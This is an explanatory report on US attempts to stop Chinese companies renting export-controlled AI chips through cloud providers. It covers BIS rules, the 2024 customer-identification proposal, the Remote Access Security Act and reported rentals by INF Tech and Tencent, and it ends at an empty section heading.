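# The US push to stop Chinese companies from renting export-controlled AI chips through the cloud

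## Why export controls did not cover renting AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to sell China the most powerful AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. But customers can also rent these chips by the hour and use them over a network while the chips stay in a data center. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them from an American or other foreign cloud company, and for years no general US rule prevented this. Proposals to change this began in Washington in 2023. A Commerce Department plan followed in 2024, then the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and then a Commerce rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, argues that a policy of keeping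 frontier AI from China eventually leads to some restriction on the cloud.

### What the chip rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. Its October 7, 2022 rule required a license to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China or Macau. BIS feared that AI models trained on these chips would help China design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its population.

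A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries from which chips might travel on to China, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. BIS generally expects to approve applications for those countries, but it expects to refuse them for Macau and for Country Group D:5, its list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

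The 2023 rule also brought in a new yardstick, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The 2 is there because the industry counts that as two operations. A chip's datasheet figure usually includes this doubling already, so it only needs to be multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each input number. A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores, and a chip that can work at several bit lengths gets its highest score. The main threshold for data center chips is 4,800. In BIS's own example, a chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

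The Nvidia H100 was a standard chip for AI training in 2023 and 2024. Its server version performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a score of roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations that skip zeros in the data, but BIS does not count it. The score is the same at 8 bits, because the H100 does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

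### Why computing time is not an export

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, a chip with a TPP of 15,800 can require a license only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or its use within one foreign country.

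BIS reads "transfer" broadly. The term covers sending a machine to a repair shop in the same country, or handing it over for storage or destruction. But there is no transfer if a technician repairs the machine on site while the authorized user keeps possession and control of it. A rented chip resembles a machine repaired on site, because it stays in its owner's rack while the customer sends in data and gets results back.

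In October 2008, long before anyone rented H100s, a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to cloud computing, then fairly new. In an advisory opinion of January 13, 2009, the bureau answered that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider also wasn't the exporter of whatever the customer computed, since the customer got the benefit of the results. A customer abroad couldn't be the exporter either, because the EAR reserve that term for someone in the United States, so ordinarily there was no exporter.

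The opinion left some exceptions. Software or manuals that the provider sends along can be exports if they are not public. A "U.S. person" also needs a license to provide any service, including cloud computing, that the person knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone located in the United States.

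When BIS wrote the 2009 letter, a license exception for exported computers already barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using those machines, in person or over a network. BIS had therefore attached a condition on remote access to hardware before, but it decided that the condition did not apply to a cloud where jobs draw on many machines at once and nobody can tell which of them a given user is on.

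BIS took the same position in two more opinions. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as a "deemed export", but in January 2011 BIS said that cloud providers did not need a deemed export license for their foreign IT administrators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *Cloud Computing* (2013). In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS said that a foreign user who runs a program on a US server without downloading it does not receive an export of it, even if the user is a foreign government and the program is restricted encryption software.

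All three opinions address narrow questions, and none concerns AI. Under all three, the test is whether a controlled item or controlled know-how has passed to someone, regardless of how much computing the customer gets. Leaving out computing power mattered little when the cloud mostly meant storage and office software, but it mattered a great deal once a few thousand chips working together for some months could produce a leading AI model. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned BIS that Chinese users could send their supercomputer workloads to machines in other countries, possibly even in the United States. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do.

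### Four routes to a rented chip

At the end of 2023, the reach of US law depended on who owned the data center and where it was. Later measures close some of these routes to renting chips and leave others open.

The simplest case is an American cloud company's data center in the United States. Its chips never leave the country, so no export takes place when the company installs them or when a customer in Shanghai logs in.

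If the same company builds in Malaysia instead, shipping the chips there is an export. BIS can require a license for that export and attach conditions to it, although the 2023 rule did not require one for Malaysia. After that, renting the chips out is again only a service. The company's legal structure also matters. The think tanks Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and Center for a New American Security (CNAS) pointed out in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, CSET's two-part 2023 paper, that a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company is not itself a U.S. person, although its American employees are.

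The US has even less control when a foreign company runs the data center abroad. CSET used the example of OVHcloud, a French company, running a data center in Indonesia. BIS can control the shipment of chips to the data center, but it can't control the later sale of computing time to a Chinese customer unless U.S. persons take part in that sale, and OVHcloud could keep Americans off its China sales team. Allied governments could not restrict the sale in the same way, because none of them has an equivalent of the U.S.-person controls.

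The fourth route is through a data center owned by a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Before the 2023 rule, a subsidiary in Singapore could buy H100s without a license because the chips were not going to China, and its parent could use them from Beijing. BIS closed this route by requiring a license, wherever the chips are going, if the seller knows that the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS said that Chinese companies could otherwise set up cloud servers in other countries and continue training their models.

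This headquarters test concerns only who receives the chip, so the same parent company in Beijing could still rent chips in somebody else's data center. The test also applies only to exports, reexports and transfers abroad. It therefore does not cover chips that a Chinese cloud company buys inside the United States for a data center in Virginia, one of CSET's examples.

### The first reports of renting

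The issue began with press reports in 2023, though people in the debate overstated what those reports showed. That March, the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, was renting access to Nvidia's A100, the predecessor to the H100. SenseTime, which makes facial-recognition software, had obtained restricted components through intermediaries. Both companies had been on the Entity List, the BIS blacklist, since 2019. The newspaper also found that AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai provider, charged $10 an hour for eight A100s.

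The SenseTime case involved buying chips rather than renting them. CSET noted that the reporting on iFlytek gave no evidence that the cloud provider was outside China. If the chips were in a Chinese data center that had bought them before October 2022, the case involved old stock, not foreign clouds. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, accordingly listed doing nothing for the moment among the government's options. By October 2023 BIS was citing "credible open source reporting" that Chinese companies were using and operating data centers abroad, but it named none of the companies.

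Better evidence came in June 2024, when The Information reported that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was renting Nvidia's most advanced chips in US data centers from the American company Oracle. This is the simplest of the four routes, and ByteDance is one of the Chinese companies with the money and staff to train large models.

In August Reuters published a review of more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases. At least 11 Chinese entities had sought access to restricted US technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, as a provider, and they went through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon account that gave it access to A100s and H100s. Amazon said that it complied with all applicable US laws, which was consistent with BIS's reading of the EAR.

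The sums in the tenders are small. At AI-Galaxy's price, $28,000 would rent one eight-chip server for just under four months, which is enough for university research but far too little to train a leading model. The tenders are good evidence that the route was open and easy to use, but they do little to establish strategic damage. The ByteDance report is more relevant to that question.

### Denying computing power, or watching its use

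The 2023 proposals had two aims that people often confused. One was to deny China this computing power, whether it bought the chips or rented them. The other was visibility, which meant letting Chinese customers rent chips while making sure that someone knew who was training what and could cut them off.

Representative Jeff Jackson, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the Cloud AI Act with Republican co-sponsors in July 2023. The bill would have barred support for the remote use of the controlled chips by entities in China or Macau, but it never got out of committee.

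CSET and CNAS had considered much the same idea in the first part of their paper, which CNAS (2023) published on May 16, and advised against it. The only legal basis available was the U.S.-person controls, which foreign competitors could avoid by reassigning their American staff, leaving American companies to bear most of the cost. Cloud companies also did not have to collect the information a ban would depend on, such as a customer's location. And a determined customer could rent a larger number of weaker chips that no rule covered. In the second part, CSET considered denying access only to Chinese military, security and intelligence users. Congress had given BIS the authority to do this in December 2022, but BIS had not yet used it. CSET thought this approach more practical but conceded that it is nearly impossible to be sure that any Chinese company is purely commercial.

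Two researchers, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, made the fullest case for visibility. In October 2023 they proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme, borrowed from banking, under which cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. Heim and Egan (2023) then put the argument to BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. (Infrastructure as a service is the renting of raw computing power, storage or networks on which customers run their own software.) They argued that the seller of a chip cannot see how it is used or recall it after the sale, while a cloud company already meters each customer's use for billing and can stop the service at any time. Renting, in their view, therefore gives Washington a kind of control that selling does not, and a blanket ban would give up that control while pushing Chinese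 customers toward less regulated providers and Chinese chips.

The proposed scheme would set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training one model, roughly what 10,000 H100s perform in ten months at 40 percent of their rated speed. Above that threshold, cloud companies would refuse customers on the Entity List and serve other Chinese customers under supervision. Below it, they would report twice a year how much computing power each region was renting, so that officials could spot a customer splitting a large job among several providers.

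Heim and Egan reasoned that American laboratories would reach each new generation of models first, so the government would learn of any danger and cut off cloud access before a Chinese customer could build an equivalent model. But cutting off access stops only future computing, and a customer who has already trained a model can keep it and run it elsewhere. If the warning comes late, or if Chinese developers are closer behind than the argument assumes, the power to cut off access is much less useful.

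BIS's October 2023 rule put no restrictions on cloud companies, as the law firm Covington noted in *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). Instead, BIS asked for comments on what further rules might be warranted, including know-your-customer (KYC) duties, and on how a cloud company could tell that a customer was developing a large AI model with dangerous uses. Alan Estevez, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, said his agency was looking for the best way to control cloud access "if we can", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Govt Mulls Blocking China's Access to Cloud GPUs*.

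CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, a response to BIS, treated denial and monitoring separately. It again advised against controls to deny access, because the headquarters test already covered the most worrying case, Chinese cloud companies' data centers abroad, and the number of Chinese customers seeking controlled chips from American clouds was "likely minimal" as long as the gap between Chinese and foreign computing stayed small. That judgment came before the ByteDance report, and it depended on the size of a gap that the chip controls are meant to widen. Monitoring posed different difficulties, in recognizing a large training run and judging whether the resulting model was dangerous.

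Both camps needed cloud companies to identify their customers, because a company cannot refuse Chinese customers or report on them until it knows who they are. Commerce began with a customer-identification rule, which it proposed in January 2024.

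## The 2024 plan to make cloud companies identify foreign customers

The customer-identification rule began as a measure against hackers. On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). Foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal trade secrets and attack infrastructure, and they could move to other servers and destroy the evidence before investigators obtained records. The order, which mentions neither AI nor China, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities.

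Commerce missed the deadline. It asked for comments in September 2021 but had not proposed a rule by October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave Commerce 90 days to propose an additional requirement that cloud companies tell the government when a foreigner used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to foreign resellers, which buy capacity from American clouds and sell it on.

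BIS put both orders into one proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29. Cloud companies would mostly have had to identify and report customers, and nobody would have needed an export license to rent a chip. BIS based the proposal on the president's emergency economic powers, which also support most US sanctions, rather than on the export rules. The proposal could therefore cover computing time even though BIS had called it a service, not an export.

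### Who would have had to check whom

The duties would have applied to any U.S. person offering infrastructure as a service, including American resellers. BIS defined the service broadly enough to include free trials, virtual servers, whole rented machines and proxy services. The plan had no chip threshold or list of countries, so a designer in Lisbon renting a small web server would have gone through the same kind of check as a Chinese laboratory renting thousands of H100s.

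BIS excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies from the proposal, as commenters had asked in 2021. The rule would probably not have covered a subsidiary in Malaysia with its own data center, although a subsidiary that resold its parent's capacity would have counted as a foreign reseller. Nor would it have covered a French company's data center in Indonesia. The proposal applied most fully to American companies' data centers in the United States, where the export rules were weakest.

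### One customer's path through the rule

Suppose the rule is in force and Blue Heron, an invented AI start-up in Shenzhen, wants to rent 10,000 H100s for ten months from an American cloud company in Virginia.

Before opening the account, the cloud company has to collect Blue Heron's name, its principal place of business, the country whose law it is organized under, the places where it will use the service, its means of payment, an email address and a telephone number. It also has to record the IP addresses Blue Heron logs in from. Trump's order had also listed national identification numbers, but BIS dropped them as unnecessary and too burdensome.

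The company must also identify Blue Heron's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25 percent of it or exercises "substantial control" over it. A founder with 60 percent counts. A chief executive with 5 percent probably does too, but BIS was still asking for comments on how to define substantial control.

Next the cloud company verifies these details, using documents, other evidence or both. It can design its own procedure, as long as it ends up with a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. BIS estimated that the check would take an employee 20 minutes. The company's written program must also set out what happens when the check fails, such as when to refuse an account, allow limited use under closer monitoring or shut the account down. The company keeps the records for two years after Blue Heron closes the account or last uses it, so that law enforcement can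 ask for them.

Once a year, the cloud company certifies its program to Commerce. The certification describes how the company checks customers and detects abuse, gives the number of its customers, lists its foreign resellers and accounts for every foreign customer it could not verify. If Blue Heron passed the check, its name does not appear, so up to this point its cloud provider knows its identity but the government may not.

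Blue Heron might instead go through a reseller in Singapore, much as the Chinese buyers in Reuters's tender documents went through intermediaries. The American company must then make sure the reseller runs an equivalent program, and give Commerce a copy of that program within ten days if asked. If the American company learns that the reseller isn't checking customers and hasn't fixed the problem, it must end the relationship within 30 days.

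A cloud company could also apply for an exemption from the identification program. To qualify, it would need an approved program for deterring abuse, with a list of warning signs, procedures for detecting and responding to them, trained staff and oversight by senior management. Commerce would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before deciding, and would count cooperation with law enforcement and data sharing with other providers in the company's favor. Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time.

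Commerce could bar customers outright only through two "special measures", both of which came from Trump's order. If the commerce secretary found that many people in a country were using American cloud services for hacking, or that a particular foreign person had a pattern of doing so, the secretary could forbid or restrict their accounts. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the secretary renewed it, and cloud companies would have at least 180 days to comply. Blue Heron's work would not qualify, because training a model is not hacking. But Commerce could recommend that the cloud company take steps to reduce the risk of such training, or review the transaction under separate rules on technology supply chains.

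### The duty to report AI training

The cloud company reports Blue Heron to the US government only if Blue Heron is training a large AI model that could help someone carry out cyberattacks. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the training. The report gives the customer's details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the finished model from theft. A foreign reseller reports to its American supplier, which passes the report on. BIS can ask further questions, but the cloud company can let the training go ahead without waiting for permission. A cloud company exempt from the identity checks must still report such training.

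"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, so a cloud company could not avoid having to report by choosing not to learn the facts. BIS gave the example of an American company that invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. If the investor has reason to believe that the credits will go toward training a covered model, it would have to report.

The proposal was much less clear about which models it covered. Its definition included any model that could aid or automate part of a cyberattack and that had either the technical features of a powerful general-purpose model or other "technical parameters of concern". The examples included finding software flaws and producing disinformation, which many ordinary language models can do. BIS said it would publish exact technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed, so companies had to comment on the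 reporting duty without knowing which models would trigger it.

Until Commerce set those conditions, Biden's order applied an interim test under which training had to take more than 10^26 operations and run on a cluster in a single data center, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. Blue Heron's ten-month run would just meet the first requirement. But its 10,000 H100s have a combined capacity of only about 10^19 operations a second at 16-bit precision, a tenth of the capacity required. A customer willing to train for longer on a smaller cluster could therefore have trained a model of the size that worried Heim and Egan without triggering a report. About three months after the proposal, the Tech Policy Press commentary *Cloud Wars* urged the administration to rework the order's computing threshold to better address the threat from China.

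### The objections and the replies

The identity checks drew 21 comments in 2021, before AI was part of the plan. BIS summarized the comments in the 2024 proposal without saying who wrote them. Commenters generally supported verifying customers but worried mainly about cost, evasion, privacy and losing business to foreign competitors.

BIS acknowledged that the plan would burden companies but noted that they could design their own checks. It estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a wide range that mostly reflects how little it knew about the market. The low figure assumes 25 affected companies. The high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which BIS did not expect to be affected, and assumes that each company has 1,000 new accounts a year to check. A thousand accounts may be far too low for the four companies that dominate the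 market. At BIS's figure of $39 per check, a cloud company with a million new foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million on the checks alone.

Some commenters thought the checks would be useless because capable hackers know how to get around them. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, made a similar complaint about the full proposal in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It shared the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but said the proposed solutions had "multiple deficiencies" that would make them ineffective. BIS partly answered this criticism by covering resellers and the people behind corporate customers.

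The objection that customers could evade the identity check is stronger for hacking than for AI training. A hacker needs a few cheap servers for a few days and can pay with a stolen card. At the $10 an hour that AI-Galaxy charged for eight older A100s, renting 10,000 chips for ten months would cost about $91 million, and a cloud company is likely to look closely at a customer of that size. A well-funded front company could still pass the check, and a customer could avoid it by moving to a foreign cloud.

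Commenters wanted the data collection to comply with European and Californian privacy law, and some feared that it would disrupt talks on data flows between the United States and other countries. BIS replied that those laws either did not protect the information or exempted it, but did not specify which exemptions applied to which information. It proposed that cloud companies protect the records with encryption or similar methods and limit access to staff who needed them.

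Some commenters warned that the special measures could lose American companies business, since foreign customers who feared being cut off might choose a cloud company based elsewhere. Under BIS's plan, the commerce secretary would have had to weigh the competitive harm to American companies before imposing a special measure. That addresses the worry about rash decisions, but customers might still leave because of the threat alone. Other commenters wanted no exemptions at all, arguing that they would weaken a rule meant to stop abuse.

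### What became of the proposal

Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and Commerce had issued no final rule when Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025. That day he revoked Biden's AI order, which had told Commerce to require the training reports and the reseller checks. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, which Trump had signed himself, so Commerce could still have finished the rule requiring basic identity checks.

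Commerce seems not to have finalized the rule. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in an automated index of federal rules, showed no final rule for the proposal in February 2026. Such an index can miss documents, but a rule binding every American cloud company would be hard to overlook. As of late 2026, the proposal appears dormant, and it is unclear whether Commerce has formally withdrawn it.

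### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, BIS tried to control the cloud by restricting the supply of chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 13, 2025 created a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* described exceptions to this requirement and an updated scheme for approving data centers in advance.

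Data center operators from certain countries could apply for approval to receive chips. Mondaq's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls* explained that BIS would cap the total processing performance each company could install in each country from 2025 to 2027. Operators would also have to meet security and reporting requirements. The caps would have limited the supply of chips abroad that Chinese companies, or anyone else, could rent. They would also have given BIS leverage over foreign cloud companies, which needed its approval to keep expanding.

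A license requirement for shipping chips would not have affected Blue Heron's use of chips already in Virginia, because those chips would not cross a border. But the rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. If Blue Heron trained such a model in Virginia and sent the weights to Shenzhen, it would be exporting a controlled item. BIS would have had some control over what a customer made with rented chips, even though the rental itself remained a service.

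In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn expected the concerns behind the AI Diffusion Rule to outlast the change of government. American AI companies and allied governments objected that the rule could weaken competitiveness and hold back innovation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the rule was not formally repealed until November 2026. In the meantime, companies could not be sure whether the parts that restated older BIS guidance still held, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

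### The May 2025 warning to cloud companies

On May 13, 2025, the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a two-page policy statement on training AI models for Chinese customers, which it presented as an update to its earlier advisory opinions (BIS 2025). The agency had concluded that access to advanced chips for training could enable military-intelligence work and weapons of mass destruction in China and the other arms-embargoed countries. Existing end-use controls, which require a license based on how an item will be used, could therefore apply.

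The statement described three situations:

- A company ships advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company with its headquarters in China.
- A foreign cloud provider already has the chips, and a change of user or use means that they will now train models for such a company.
- A U.S. person provides support or services, knowing that they may assist such training.

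In each case, a license could be required if the person involved also knew that the model would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The case of chips already in place departs furthest from the older opinions, in which BIS had treated a chip that stayed in its owner's rack as not transferred. BIS now warned that a new use for the same chip could count as a transfer.

The statement covered training a model but not running a finished one, and it did not ban all training for Chinese companies. An American cloud company could still rent chips to Blue Heron for an ordinary shopping assistant, as long as it did not know of a prohibited use. That condition was difficult to apply because "knowledge" legally includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS warned companies not to "self-blind". Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* pointed out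 that the guidance was not a regulation but could itself give exporters the "knowledge" that triggers a license requirement.

BIS also warned that it could put foreign cloud companies on the Entity List for training models that might support such uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. A company in Malaysia could lose its supply of American chips because of a customer that no US regulation had required it to identify.

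## The Remote Access Security Act and the argument over it, 2024 to 2026

BIS's May 2025 warning applied only when a company knew that a model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a license for the renting itself. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, wrote the bill. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, but neither had become law by early December 2026.

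### What the bill would add to the law

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. H.R. 2683, the version that passed in 2026, would add "remote access" to that list throughout the act. Its text, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), sets four main conditions for remote access:

- The item is subject to US jurisdiction.
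- A foreign person reaches it through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- That person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The commerce secretary determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

The first condition extends the bill beyond the United States. Nvidia's advanced chips generally stay subject to US rules wherever they go, so BIS could regulate their rental in Virginia, in an American company's data center in Malaysia or in a French company's data center in Indonesia. Its authority would no longer depend on whether an American took part in the sale.

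The bill covers negligent as well as deliberate access, but does not change the standard of intent for criminal convictions. It also extends ECRA's provisions on licensing, enforcement and penalties to remote access.

But the bill would not itself ban any rentals. It does not name a country, set a chip threshold or give BIS a deadline. If Congress passed it and BIS wrote no new rule, Blue Heron could keep renting H100s in Virginia. Before issuing a rule, Commerce would have to tell one committee in each chamber what risk the rule would address, how, and what it might cost the economy, but the committees could not veto the rule.

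Supporters sometimes said the bill would do more than this. In the 2024 House debate (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2024), Lawler said that once his bill became law, all chip exports, "including through the cloud, will be prohibited". In 2026 Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, argued that the bill "demands that the administration act". Neither version of the bill prohibits all chip exports or requires the administration to act.

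### How the versions differ

The 2024 bill, H.R. 8152, was narrower in that it covered only items on the Commerce Control List, the part of the EAR that lists the more sensitive goods, software and technology. It also gave examples of serious risks. These included training an AI model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, automate cyberattacks or escape human control, as well as using hacking tools or quantum computers that could enable cyberattacks.

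Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025 with a much broader text. As introduced, the House version of the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) required no finding of risk and let the commerce secretary add "any other form of access" by regulation. Before the 2026 vote, the House removed that clause and required a finding of risk, but it did not restore the limit to listed items or the examples.

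In December 2025, Senators Dave McCormick (Republican, Pennsylvania) and Ron Wyden (Democrat, Oregon) introduced S. 3519, a more limited Senate version of the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). It applies only to a "foreign person of concern", meaning the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, people under their jurisdiction, and companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in those countries.

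| | H.R. 8152 (House, 2024) | H.R. 2683 (House, 2026) | S. 3519 (Senate, introduced 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Commerce Control List | Anything subject to US jurisdiction | Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Foreign persons of concern |
| Connection | Any network | Any network | Infrastructure as a service only |
| User's location | Away from the item | Away from the item | Away from the item and outside the US |
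| Risk | Use "may pose" a serious risk | Secretary finds that use "could pose" one | Secretary finds that use "has demonstrated" one |
| Expiry | None | None | After 10 years |

Under the Senate bill, a Chinese company's engineers could log in to controlled chips from an office in California without a license. The bill might also not cover a service that trains models for customers without renting them the machines. Because it requires that the risk has already appeared, BIS might have to wait for evidence of harm before acting. It is unclear whether one dangerous use of a chip would justify controls on all chips of that type.

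Members sometimes confused the House and Senate versions. In the 2026 House debate, Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, described the bill as limited to users from the four adversary countries. That is the Senate's definition, but the House was voting on a text that covers foreigners from any country.

### Where the Senate stands

The House passed H.R. 8152 by voice vote on September 9, 2024, as part of a package of China bills that Speaker Mike Johnson had organized, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024). The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee the next day and expired there when that Congress ended in January 2025.

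The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 2683 by 51 votes to 0, and the full House passed it by 369 to 22. The bill then went to the same Senate committee, and PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed it there in June 2026. S. 3519 also went to that committee, and there is no sign that the Senate had voted on either bill by early December.

In July, congressional leaders chose three export-control measures for the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes, but the Remote Access Security Act was not one of them. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that they chose the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of the best chips to China; the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track chips; and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

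Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) listed the Remote Access Security Act among four chip bills that lawmakers were pressing colleagues to pass.

On December 3, Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott signaled support for chip measures in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act now also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, in language McCormick backs, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). A control on renting could therefore become law even if the Remote Access Security Act never gets a vote. If that bill is neither voted on nor included in another law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

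### The INF Tech and Tencent cases

No speaker in the January 2026 House debate named a Chinese company that was renting chips, but newspapers had recently described two. Both were using Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a California server maker. Aivres sold 32 server racks, each with 72 chips, to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, and Indosat made them available to INF Tech.

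In December the Financial Times reported that Tencent, the Chinese owner of the messaging service WeChat, was using Blackwells through Datasection, a Japanese cloud company. Datasection had about 15,000 of the chips, and Tencent had contracted for much of that capacity through an intermediary.

Neither report showed that anyone had broken US law. Indosat and Datasection are not headquartered in China, so the headquarters test did not apply to them, and BIS was no longer enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. The later use of the chips was a service rather than an export. The May 2025 guidance could still have required a license if someone involved had known of a prohibited use, but neither newspaper reported that anyone had.

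A Blackwell B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly 2.3 times as many as an H100. INF Tech's chips were therefore equivalent to about 5,200 H100s and Datasection's to about 34,000. At 40 percent of their rated speed, INF Tech's chips would need about 19 months for a training run at Heim and Egan's threshold, and Datasection's would need about three months if Tencent had all of them. The Japanese deal was therefore large enough to matter for training leading models, while the Indonesian one was more modest.

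Together the two cases come to at most about 39,000 H100 equivalents. This figure covers only what two newspapers found, and the total that Chinese companies rent abroad may be several times higher. Supporters gave no estimate of that total in the January debate, nor did McCormick and Wyden when they introduced their bill.

### The supporters' case

Supporters mostly argued that export rules should treat renting a chip the same as buying one. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Wyden objected to foreign countries getting around export bans "just by accessing servers over the internet", in the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). A rented chip does the same calculations as a purchased one when training a given model,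 so the INF Tech and Tencent deals support the argument for equal treatment even though they were legal.

McCormick added that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models on chips they reach remotely. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, repeats the point. This is overstated, because BIS had already claimed authority over some training in May 2025, and in November 2026 it issued a rule on data centers without waiting for the bill. The bill would still give BIS a firmer legal basis and let it cover rentals in the United States.

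Many Republicans also presented the bill as part of a race against the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Lawler told the House that the CCP could reach American technology through the cloud. Huizenga warned of a world in which Americans were "subservient" to the party, and wanted "Silicon Valley, not Xinjiang" to remain the center of AI. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, used similar language about the November 2026 rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called China "our foremost enemy" and spoke of protecting "America's lead in the AI race".

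Democrats supported the bill partly as a rebuke to President Trump. Jasmine Crockett of Texas co-led it for the Democrats in the House. Amo said that Biden's Diffusion Rule was meant to stop adversaries from using American chips remotely, and that Trump had dropped it without replacing it. He said that by voting for the bill, members would be telling Trump to do more.

People who describe competition with China as a race tend to treat Chinese companies and the Communist Party as one actor. The known customers were businesses, and neither newspaper reported that they trained military models. Supporters of the bill can reply that the companies and the party are hard to separate. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of companies that it says work with China's military, a label Tencent disputes.

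The framing also widens the purpose of the controls. Who the customer is and what it is training matter a great deal if the aim is to keep chips away from weapons designers. But if the aim is to stay ahead in AI, even a company developing a shopping assistant is a problem, because its experience and revenue help the Chinese industry. The bill lets the commerce secretary choose between these aims, requiring only a finding of "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

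### The objections

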